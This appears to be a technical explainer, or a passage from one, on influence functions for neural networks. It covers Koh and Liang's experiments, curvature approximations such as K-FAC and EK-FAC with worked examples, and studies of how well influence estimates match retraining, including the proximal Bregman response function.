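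The model's weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then picked one misclassified child at random and ranked the training patients by influence. The four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients. The three who had been readmitted pushed the model towards its error, and the fourth pushed against it. A related calculation of the effect of altering a training example's features confirmed that the marker for childhood accounted for much of this influence. An analyst who already suspected age could have found the problem by counting, but the ranking could reveal it to one who did not. The model was linear, though, and the planted fault involved only four patients, which made them easy to single out.

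Koh and Liang also looked for wrong labels among 4,147 training emails, after flipping the spam label on a random tenth of them. To put the most suspicious emails first for a person to check, they ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, which estimates how badly the model would predict the email if it had not been in the training set. Apart from sign and scale, this influence is gᵀH⁻¹g, the quantity in Cook's 1986 measure of a case's effect on the fit. Over 40 repetitions, checking emails in this order restored the model's accuracy faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

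Influence can also distinguish models that give the same answer for different reasons. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish, then compared them on a test image of a fish that both got right. One was a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel. Its influential training images were close to the test image in pixel values, and fish mostly helped the prediction while dogs mostly hurt it. The other was Inception v3, a large image network, with every layer frozen except the top one. Its two most helpful training images shared the distinctive markings of clownfish, and some other helpful ones were dogs.

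They also flipped the Inception classifier's prediction on 335 of 591 test images, for each one using influence to make an imperceptible change to a single training image.

### Early use on language, and the cost of each query

Other researchers soon used the method to study confidence in individual predictions and biases in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tried it on BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. They trained BERT to judge whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another. To keep the computation manageable, they froze eight of the twelve layers and used only 10,000 training examples, but one query still took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

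Han and colleagues checked the rankings by deleting a tenth of the training examples and retraining. Deleting those that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 6.0% on reviews and 11.6% on sentence pairs. Random deletions lowered it by 1.7% on reviews and raised it by 0.1% on sentence pairs. Deleting the examples that most opposed a prediction raised confidence by only 0.2% on reviews and 2.0% on sentence pairs. The test supports the top of the ranking but gives little evidence about the size of any single example's influence.

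In one query, the model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from a sentence with nearly the same words. The training example that most supported this judgment was a pair of identical sentences. This fits a known shortcut in which a model treats shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from another. Highlighting important words in the query would not have shown which training examples encouraged the judgment.

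Queries became much slower with a larger training set. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FastIF*, needed more than two hours for a single query with 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 training examples. Most of that time went into computing a gradient for every training example, while the inverse product took minutes. They cut the total to about a minute and a half, on four processors, partly by considering only the 1,000 training examples most similar to the query. This shortcut misses many influential examples, because they need not be similar to the query. A shortlist of 5,000 contained only about 20% of the most influential examples, and one of 50,000 about 60%.

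LiSSA was also difficult to set up. Guo and colleagues used 1,000 to 2,000 steps and found that sampling one example per step was enough for their model. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows that LiSSA may not converge if each step samples too few examples. It derives suitable settings from the largest curvature value and the sum of all curvature values. With enough damping, LiSSA can run on large models, but the paper recommends it mainly as a check on faster approximations.

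### Removing groups of examples

The formula assumes that the model changes very little, and a faster solver would not have removed that restriction. Koh and Liang therefore left open how all the patients from one hospital might affect a model. Koh, Ang and colleagues studied this question in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), using logistic regressions on five datasets. From each dataset they removed 1,700 different groups, one at a time, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They estimated a group's effect on a prediction or test loss by adding up the influences of its members.

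The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were usually too small, partly because the Hessian still includes the curvature of the examples being removed, as in the five-number example. Removing that curvature made the estimates much more accurate, but it requires computing a new inverse for every group. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the correlation does not hold, so the good rankings depend on properties of the real datasets.

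Basu and colleagues added a second-order term that accounts for interactions between the members of a group. When they removed half the training data from a logistic regression on MNIST, the term improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 55%. On deep networks, the method didn't give good estimates across the groups they tested, with or without the term.

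## Kronecker-factored curvature: an approximation built to train networks faster

Iterative solvers such as LiSSA have to start again for every query, or for every update when an optimizer uses them. K-FAC avoids this by approximating the curvature matrix with one that a computer can store and invert directly. Applying the inverse to another gradient then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

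### Newton's method

Gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by a single number, the step size. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 along one parameter and 1 along another. With a step size of 1/100, gradient descent reaches the minimum along the steep parameter in one step, but each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance along the shallow one. Covering 99% of the initial distance takes about 460 steps. The step size can't be much larger, because above 2/100 each step along the steep parameter overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

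Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it reaches the minimum of this loss in one step. For a more complicated loss R, it uses a quadratic approximation around the current parameters θ:

*M(δ) = R(θ) + ∇R(θ)ᵀδ + ½δᵀBδ*

Here δ is the change in the parameters and B is a curvature matrix, which in Newton's method is the Hessian. If M curves upward in every direction, its lowest point is at δ = −B⁻¹∇R(θ). Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, describes gradient descent as the same calculation with equal curvature in every direction. To be safe, that curvature has to be as large as the largest true curvature, which makes the updates needlessly small in all other directions.

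In neural networks, the Hessian is too large to store and often has directions of negative curvature, which hinders both Newton's method and influence calculations. Newton's method also relies on a quadratic approximation to the loss, M, that is accurate only near the current parameters, so a full step can increase the loss.

### Amari's natural gradient

In 1998 Shun-ichi Amari derived a different curvature matrix by reconsidering what "steepest descent" means. Steepness is the change in loss per unit of distance, so the steepest direction depends on how one measures distance, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains. Ordinary gradient descent uses the straight-line distance between two settings of the parameters.

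This can be a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Suppose a model's only parameter is the probability that a coin lands heads. Raising it from 0.500 to 0.501 hardly alters the model's predictions, while raising it from 0.010 to 0.011 makes heads 10% more likely. Amari's method measures distance by the KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two models give to an outcome, for outcomes drawn from one of them. By this measure, the second change is about 25 times as large as the first.

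For a small change d in the parameters, the KL divergence is approximately ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix:

*F = E[∇log p(y | x, θ) ∇log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ]*

E stands for an average. To estimate F, one takes an input x from the training data, samples a label y from the probabilities the model predicts for x, and computes the gradient of that label's log-probability. Multiplying each entry of this gradient by every entry, including itself, gives a square matrix, and F is the average of these matrices over many inputs and labels. For the coin, F is the number 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01.

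The natural gradient is F⁻¹∇R. Its negative is the direction that lowers the loss most for a given small change in the model's predictions. If the steps are very small, the predictions follow the same path however the parameters are written. For example, if the coin model stored the odds of heads instead of the probability, natural gradient descent would still move through the same predictions at the same pace, while ordinary gradient descent would move through them at a different pace.

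Martens found this geometric argument incomplete. It justifies a direction for tiny steps, but practical training needs large ones, and it gives no obvious reason why a large step along the natural gradient should lower the loss more than an ordinary gradient step. He argued that F works because it approximates the Hessian. On this view, the natural gradient is a form of Newton's method, so it needs the same precautions, including damping.

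### The Gauss-Newton Hessian, and when it equals the Fisher matrix

A network's loss can curve for two reasons. The loss may be a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs may be curved functions of the parameters. The Hessian for one example has a term for each:

*H = JᵀH_L J + Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ*

The network's outputs are z₁, z₂ and so on. J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter, and H_L is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, is the average of the first term over the training set. Dropping the second term amounts to treating the outputs as linear in the parameters. In linear and logistic regression they are exactly linear, so G equals H.

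A tiny network shows how the Gauss-Newton Hessian can differ from the Hessian. The network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, so an input of 1 produces the output uv. The target is 4, the loss is half the squared error, and both weights are currently 1. In the direction that raises both weights equally, the Hessian has a curvature of −1, even though raising both is a sensible way to reach the target. The Gauss-Newton Hessian has a curvature of 2 in that direction, and dividing the gradient by 2 gives a step that raises both weights to 2.5 and lowers the loss from 4.5 to about 2.5. In the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, the Hessian has a curvature of 3 and the Gauss-Newton Hessian has a curvature of 0, so the Gauss-Newton Hessian can underestimate curvature as well as overestimate it. The two matrices agree once both weights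 are 2 and the output is correct.

They agree there because each part of the discarded term includes a factor ∂L/∂zⱼ, which is zero when the prediction is exactly right. The remaining term never produces negative curvature if the loss curves upward as a function of the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the correct label) both do. Contributions from different examples therefore cannot cancel each other out, which makes G easier than H to estimate from a sample of the data. Several researchers, including Martens, found that G worked much better than H for training neural networks.

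The Fisher matrix has almost the same form as G:

*F = E[JᵀF_z J]*

F_z is the Fisher matrix of the predicted distribution with respect to the outputs z. F and G are equal whenever F_z equals H_L, which happens if the curvature of the loss in z is the same for every possible label. Language models and most classifiers meet this condition. They convert their raw output scores into probabilities p with the softmax function and use cross-entropy as the loss, which gives

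*H_L = diag(p) − ppᵀ*

where diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The correct label does not appear in this expression. With two classes, it reduces to the product p(1 − p) that determined each example's curvature in logistic regression. The equality requires z to be the raw scores, so one has to count the softmax as part of the loss instead of as part of the network.

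F can also come close to the full Hessian, H, though this is not assured when the model fits the data badly. As the fit improves, the labels the model would sample come to resemble the real ones, and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) points out that F then ideally approaches H. Near such an optimum, the natural gradient and Newton's method behave very similarly.

Sampling the labels from the model is essential. Many researchers have used the labels in the training data instead, because training already computes those gradients. The result is the empirical Fisher, and Martens constructed a one-parameter case in which it fails badly. The model predicts θ, the target is 0 and the loss is ½θ². The true curvature and the Fisher matrix are both 1, so dividing the gradient by F leads straight to the minimum. The empirical Fisher is the squared gradient, θ², which vanishes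 as θ approaches the minimum. At θ = 0.1, dividing the gradient by it moves θ to −9.9. (The names are a trap for readers, since statisticians sometimes use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine-learning researchers call simply the Fisher.)

### From a layer's gradient to two small matrices

G and F have as many entries as the Hessian, so they also need a more compact form. Martens and Grosse derived one from the way a network computes its gradients. A fully connected layer multiplies its input activations, a list of numbers a, by a matrix of weights W. It passes the result, s = Wa, through a simple nonlinear function and on to the next layer. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards from the loss to find g, the gradient with respect to s.

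The weight that connects input i to output j affects the loss only by multiplying aᵢ and adding the result to sⱼ. Its gradient is therefore gⱼaᵢ, and the gradient for the whole layer is the outer product gaᵀ. If a is (2, 0, 1) and g is (3, −1), the three weights into the first output have gradients 6, 0 and 3, and the three into the second have gradients −2, 0 and −1. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the 8,192 numbers in a and g determine the gradients of all 16.8 million weights.

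An entry of the Fisher matrix is the average product of two weights' gradients. For one weight from input i to output j and another from input k to output l, it is E[aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ]. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

*E[aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ] ≈ E[aᵢaₖ] × E[gⱼgₗ]*

Let A be the matrix of all the averages E[aᵢaₖ] and S the matrix of all the averages E[gⱼgₗ]. The layer's whole curvature matrix is approximately A ⊗ S, the Kronecker product of A and S, formed by replacing each entry of A with that entry times S. If A is 2 × 2 and S is 3 × 3, the product is 6 × 6, with one row for each of the layer's six weights.

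The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses:

*(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹*

A computer can multiply a gradient by the inverse curvature without writing out this product. If V is a gradient for the layer, arranged in the same shape as W, the result is S⁻¹VA⁻¹. After inverting A and S once, the computer can process each new gradient with two matrix multiplications.

For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the exact block of the curvature matrix has 16.8 million rows and columns, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take more than a petabyte. A and S together have 33.6 million entries and take about 134 megabytes. Inverting an n × n matrix takes roughly n³ operations, so inverting the exact block would take about 4.7 × 10²¹ operations, and inverting the two factors takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹.

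This applies to one layer. The simplest version of K-FAC also treats the layers separately, setting to zero every entry of the Fisher matrix that links weights in different layers. Martens and Grosse justified this by noting that the Fisher matrix is the covariance matrix of the weights' gradients, so each row of its inverse contains, apart from a scaling factor, the best coefficients for predicting one weight's gradient from all the others. The most useful predictors of a weight's gradient are probably the gradients of other weights in the same layer, so the entries of the inverse that link different layers should be small. In a small test network they were, though the corresponding entries of the Fisher matrix itself were not. The next most useful predictors are in the neighbouring layers, so Martens and Grosse also developed a more complicated version that keeps the links between adjacent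 layers.

Tom Heskes proposed a similar Kronecker-factored approximation in 2000. Martens and Grosse made it practical for larger networks by improving the damping and estimating S faster. Their estimate of S needed only one label sampled from the model for each input and one extra backpropagation pass.

### How the factorization can go wrong

Replacing the average of a product with a product of averages is exact if the activations are independent of the gradients. When labels are sampled from the model, the gradients for any given input average to zero, so activations and gradients are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. The approximation can still fail if the inputs that activate a unit strongly also tend to produce unusually large gradients, whether positive or negative.

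Martens and Grosse called this a major approximation that was unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions. They tested it on a partly trained digit classifier with layers of 20 units, small enough to compute the exact Fisher matrix, and found that K-FAC reproduced the matrix's coarse structure. They also derived an upper bound on the error, which is zero if the activations and gradients jointly follow a normal distribution. Summed over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers, the bound was 4,135, fairly close to the actual error of 2,894. However, they knew of no reason why the distribution should be close to normal in practice.

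In a small example, a layer has two inputs and one output, and therefore two weights. With probability 3/4 the input is (1, 0) and the output gradient is 1 or −1, equally often. With probability 1/4 the input is (0, 1) and the output gradient is larger, at 3 or −3.

The true curvature is 3/4 × 1² = 0.75 along the first weight and 1/4 × 3² = 2.25 along the second. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the two inputs are never active together. In K-FAC, A has 3/4 and 1/4 on its diagonal, and S is the average squared gradient, 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 9 = 3. Their product swaps the two curvatures, giving 2.25 for the first weight and 0.75 for the second. K-FAC accounts correctly for how often each input occurs, but it applies the same average squared gradient to both.

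This also reverses the order of two training passages' influence scores. Suppose that raising either weight by a given amount makes the query's answer more likely by the same amount. One passage pushes the first weight up with strength 1, and the other does the same to the second weight. Dividing each push by the curvature along its weight gives the scores below. They include scores from EK-FAC, which restores the true curvatures.

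| Method | Curvature along weight 1 | Curvature along weight 2 | Score of passage pushing weight 1 | Score of passage pushing weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| K-FAC | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| EK-FAC | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

The exact calculation makes the passage that pushes weight 1 three times as influential as the other, but K-FAC makes it a third as influential. Damping narrows the gap but leaves the order wrong. With λ = 1, the exact scores are 0.57 and 0.31, and K-FAC's are 0.31 and 0.57. The error also affects passages whose pushes are typical of this layer, with strength 1 for the common input and 3 for the rare one. Both should score 1.33, but K-FAC gives them 0.44 and 4.

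### EK-FAC: measuring the curvature along each direction

The correction that George and colleagues introduced relies on the eigenvectors of a curvature matrix. Along an eigenvector, the matrix acts like a single number, so a push in that direction shifts the parameters along the same line. This number, the eigenvalue, is the curvature in that direction. In the example, the eigenvectors point along the two weights, but in a real layer each one usually combines many weights.

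The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A with those of S, and each eigenvalue is the product of one eigenvalue from each matrix. In the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, K-FAC therefore derives 16.8 million curvature values from 8,192 eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures each of the 16.8 million values individually.

Let the columns of Q_A and Q_S be the eigenvectors of A and S. For each sampled gradient V, one computes Q_SᵀVQ_A, which expresses the gradient in terms of the eigenvectors instead of the original weights. Squaring each entry and averaging over many samples gives Λ, a table of measured curvatures in the same shape as W. With damping λ, the inverse curvature turns a gradient V into

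*Q_S [(Q_SᵀVQ_A) ÷ (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ*

where λ is added to every entry of Λ and the division is entry by entry. In words, one rotates the gradient, divides by the curvatures and rotates back. EK-FAC stores Q_A, Q_S and Λ, which comes to 50.3 million numbers for this layer, half as many again as K-FAC's two factors.

Damping is simpler in EK-FAC, which can add λ directly to every curvature value. In K-FAC, doing this gives A ⊗ S + λI, which is no longer a single Kronecker product, so the quick inverse does not apply. Martens and Grosse instead added a constant to each factor before multiplying them. Their method also adds unwanted cross terms, yet it often trained networks better than exact damping, for reasons they could not fully explain.

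George and colleagues proved that, among approximations that use K-FAC's eigenvectors, EK-FAC has the smallest total squared error across the entries of the matrix. This total does not change when the true and approximate matrices are both rotated into the basis of those eigenvectors. In that basis the approximation has only diagonal entries, so its error is smallest when they equal the diagonal of the true matrix, which is what EK-FAC measures. K-FAC uses the same eigenvectors with other values, so its total error can never be smaller than EK-FAC's.

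EK-FAC does not correct errors in K-FAC's eigenvectors. Suppose a layer with two weights and one output receives the input (2, 1) with an output gradient of ±1 half the time, and the input (2, −1) with an output gradient of ±3 the other half. K-FAC and EK-FAC both give a curvature matrix with 20 and 5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The true matrix has the same diagonal, but its off-diagonal entries are −8. If a passage's gradient with respect to the weights is (0, 1) and the query's is (1, 0), both approximations give the passage a score of zero, while the exact score is 8/36, or about 0.22.

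A smaller error in the matrix also does not guarantee a smaller error in its inverse, as George and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. Large entries dominate the total squared error, while the inverse is most sensitive to the smallest curvatures. Researchers therefore have to test each approximation's effect on attribution separately.

### The training experiments

Martens and Grosse tested K-FAC on three autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then try to reconstruct it. The images were handwritten digits, artificial curves and faces. Optimization researchers already used these tasks as a standard benchmark because the networks are hard to train. The baseline was gradient descent on small batches with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Other researchers had already tuned this baseline for the same tasks. Each method ran on a single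 computer with one graphics processor and started from the same parameters.

On all three tasks, K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per update than the baseline. It also reduced the training error much faster, even though each update took longer. Much of the extra time went into processing larger batches, which grew from 1,000 images to the entire training set by the 500th update. The baseline used batches of 250 or 500, the sizes that gave it the most progress per second among those tried. The version of K-FAC that links adjacent layers typically made 25% to 40% more progress per update than the simpler one, but its advantage per second was moderate.

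To reduce the computation K-FAC's updates needed, Martens and Grosse recomputed the inverses only once every 20 updates, because the curvature changed slowly, and ran the extra backpropagation on an eighth of each batch. They also kept running averages of A and S, so the curvature estimate could draw on far more data than a single batch. Methods that rely on Hessian-vector products cannot easily do this, because they never store the matrix.

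These results are strong evidence that K-FAC could speed up training on difficult benchmarks, but they do not show that its approximate inverse is accurate, because the optimizer had several ways to correct a poor approximation. It rescaled each proposed update using the exact Fisher matrix, which takes only a few matrix-vector products, and adjusted the damping during training, as Martens's earlier optimizer did. In one of Martens and Grosse's tests, the update without rescaling lowered the loss only when the damping was very large. K-FAC also needed its own form of momentum to be significantly faster than the baseline. An influence calculation uses the approximate inverse once, with none of these corrections.

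George and colleagues compared EK-FAC with K-FAC, ordinary gradient descent and Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each parameter separately. One task was an eight-layer autoencoder for handwritten digits. They tested two forms of EK-FAC, one that measured the curvatures from the current batch and one that kept a running average. Both lowered the training loss more per pass through the data than the other three methods. In elapsed time, the running-average form was faster than K-FAC, and the other form was about as fast as K-FAC.

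George and colleagues also trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On VGG11, an 11-layer network, EK-FAC made more progress per pass through the data than K-FAC when both updated their eigenvectors or inverses only once every 500 batches. K-FAC matched EK-FAC in training time when it used batches of 200 images instead of 500, perhaps because it could then update its curvature estimate more often during each pass. On ResNet34, a 34-layer network, the running-average form of EK-FAC was faster than K-FAC and gradient descent, both per pass and in training time, at several batch sizes. They reported these comparisons as training curves and gave no overall speed-up factor.

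A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative for influence functions. George and colleagues chose the autoencoder's fourth layer, which has 250 inputs and 30 outputs, because its exact curvature block was small enough to compute. They fixed the eigenvectors at the start of training and compared each approximation's eigenvalues with the true ones as training continued. K-FAC's eigenvalues quickly diverged from the true values, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer. This is direct evidence that measuring the curvatures helps, although the experiment covered only one layer and, like all of their training experiments, used the empirical Fisher.

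### Beyond optimization

Other researchers soon used the same factors for other purposes. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) mentions pruning (removing unneeded parts of a network), merging several models into one, and Bayesian deep learning (estimating how uncertain a model's parameters are). K-FAC originally covered only fully connected layers, but *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) lists extensions to convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, and Grosse and colleagues adapted EK-FAC to transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

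Kronecker-factored curvature is in one respect easier to use for influence functions than for training, because a finished model's parameters stay fixed and the curvature estimate never goes out of date. Treating the layers separately also makes the influence score a sum with one term per layer, so researchers can see which parts of the network contribute most.

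## What the estimates measure in a neural network

The derivation of the influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that this is the only minimum, and that the loss curves upward there in every direction. Regularized logistic regression meets all three conditions, but a neural network usually meets none of them.

Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, and the one that training finds depends on the starting values. Suppose a linear model with weights a and b has to fit two examples, one with inputs (1, 0) and target 1, the other with inputs (1, 1) and target 3. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent reaches a = 1 and b = 2, which fits both examples. If the example with target 3 is then deleted, training again from zero gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the prediction for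 inputs (1, 1) drops from 3 to 1. But if training continues from a = 1 and b = 2, the weights don't change, because they already fit the remaining example.

The influence function is also zero, since an example that the model fits perfectly has zero gradient. This derivative is correct because training still ends at a = 1 and b = 2 if the example keeps any weight above zero. The entire effect appears when the weight reaches zero, much as in Cook's case with a leverage of 0.95.

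The other two conditions also fail. Developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum, partly to keep the model from fitting noise, and the loss usually has flat or downward-curving directions. Damping makes the curvature matrix invertible, but it also changes the estimate.

### The fragility experiments

Koh and Liang had shown that influence estimates agreed well with retraining in a network of 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this holds for larger networks. They ranked training examples by their influence on a test example, deleted the top-ranked examples one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes. Like Koh and Liang, they retrained from the existing parameters instead of from scratch.

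The first experiments used the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers, and a network small enough that its exact Hessian could be computed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that adds curvature in every direction, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's single hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. LiSSA's approximate inverse did only slightly worse than the exact one, so most of the error came from the formula itself.

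For larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues compared the effects of the 40 most influential training images on two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. These are the correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
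| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The correlations generally fell as the networks got deeper, but not consistently. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for VGG13 was higher without weight decay (0.79) than with it. In the small convolutional network, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It was much lower for training images with middling or low scores than for the most influential ones.

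On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining was unreliable at this scale. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the data, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of this size could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence for or against the formula.

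### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the evaluation might be causing the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times from different random starting parameters and found no significant effect of width or depth on the rank correlation. This weakens the original finding, for which Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests, but it does not prove that size has no effect. The two groups agreed about networks larger than those used for Iris. Influence estimates did well for a small fully connected network on MNIST and poorly for the bigger models.

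Epifano and colleagues also criticized rank correlation as a measure, because it was about 0.85 both in a case where the estimates followed the actual changes closely and in one where they differed greatly. They objected to retraining from the existing parameters as well. During retraining, the test example's loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they took as a sign that the model had left its original minimum. If so, the measured change would include movement unrelated to the deleted example.

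They could not identify exactly where the test fails. Their results give reason to distrust low correlations but do not show that the influence estimates were right.

### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) separated the disagreement between leave-one-out retraining and the influence estimate into five parts. They started from retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate.

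The first change is to continue training from the trained parameters (a warm start) instead of the original random ones (a cold start). The difference between the results is the warm-start gap, which appeared in the example with two weights. The second change adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which has the same effect as damping and creates the proximity gap. The third replaces the training loss with an objective that the trained parameters already minimize, so the result no longer includes the effect of training for longer. This creates the non-convergence gap. The fourth replaces the actual solution of this new problem with a first-order approximation, which introduces linearization error. Finally, LiSSA computes that approximation inexactly, which introduces solver error.

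Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and measured how far each deletion moved the network's outputs on the training data. The table gives the average distances for five of their models. The transformer is a small two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
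|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer network, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps account for nearly all the disagreement, although damping matters little in two of the networks. Bae and colleagues call these three "gaps" instead of errors because each is the difference between the correct answers to two different questions. Only linearization and the solver introduce errors into the calculation. These errors were tiny in the image models but larger in the transformer, the model most like those in the 2023 language-model study.

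These results conflict with those of Basu and colleagues in two ways. Basu and colleagues found that warm and cold starts gave similar results, whereas Bae and colleagues found a large gap in most networks. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship between a network's depth and the size of any of the five parts. Both groups found that weight decay reduced the disagreement.

### The question that influence functions answer

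After the first three changes, what remains is a well-defined problem. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, and let ε be the extra weight on an example z, so that ε = −1/n removes it. The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, gives the parameters θ that minimize

*(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²*

Here f(xᵢ, θ) is the network's output for the training input xᵢ, and D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output u has moved from the old output v:

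*D(u, v) = ℓ(u) − ℓ(v) − ∇ℓ(v)ᵀ(u − v)*

The function ℓ maps the network's output to the loss on that training example. D is the height of this loss at u above its tangent at v. When the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared difference between the two outputs. When the loss is cross-entropy, D is the KL divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. Neither depends on the correct label, so the divergence term penalizes any change in the model's predictions, including improvements.

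The term εL(z, θ) changes the weight on z. The last term penalizes distance from the trained parameters, with strength equal to the damping λ. In effect, the PBRF describes how the trained model would change if the weight on z changed while the model's other predictions and its parameters stayed as close as possible to what they were.

When ε is zero, the two penalties are the only terms left. Neither can be negative and both are zero at θˢ, so θˢ is the solution even if training had not converged. For a small ε, the parameters shift by a small amount δ and the outputs change by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. To second order, the average divergence is then ½δᵀGδ, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The problem becomes minimizing

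*½δᵀGδ + ε∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀδ + (λ/2)δᵀδ*

Setting the gradient to zero gives

*δ = −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ)*

which is exactly the damped Gauss-Newton influence estimate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give a fuller proof. They point out that G + λI can always be inverted for the usual losses, whereas the original derivation had to assume this of the Hessian.

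Researchers had adopted damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian because the ordinary Hessian was hard to work with. Both are part of the PBRF's definition, so changing the damping strength λ also changes the quantity being estimated. A larger λ keeps the response closer to the existing parameters. In Bae and colleagues' tests, increasing λ reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the gap from retraining.

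Fitting the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 illustrates the non-convergence gap. The loss is lowest at 4, but suppose training stopped at 3.5. Deleting the 4 and training to convergence raises the fitted value by 0.5, to 4. All of this change comes from the extra training, because the mean of the remaining numbers is still 4. The PBRF without damping gives a change of −0.125, and the first-order estimate is −0.1. Both describe the 4's effect on a model currently at 3.5 rather than its effect on the final mean.

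### What agreement with the PBRF establishes

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with the results of cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the correlations were:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
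| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the PBRF column are far higher than those in the others. The exact values in the retraining columns are less reliable, because each correlation comes from only 20 deletions, and chance can easily produce values as large as 0.4. The −0.55 is especially doubtful because the corresponding rank correlation is 0.01, so a few extreme cases probably account for it. Bae and colleagues also report −0.10 for the same comparison in an appendix. They deleted random examples, which typically have smaller effects than the highly ranked ones that Basu and colleagues deleted.

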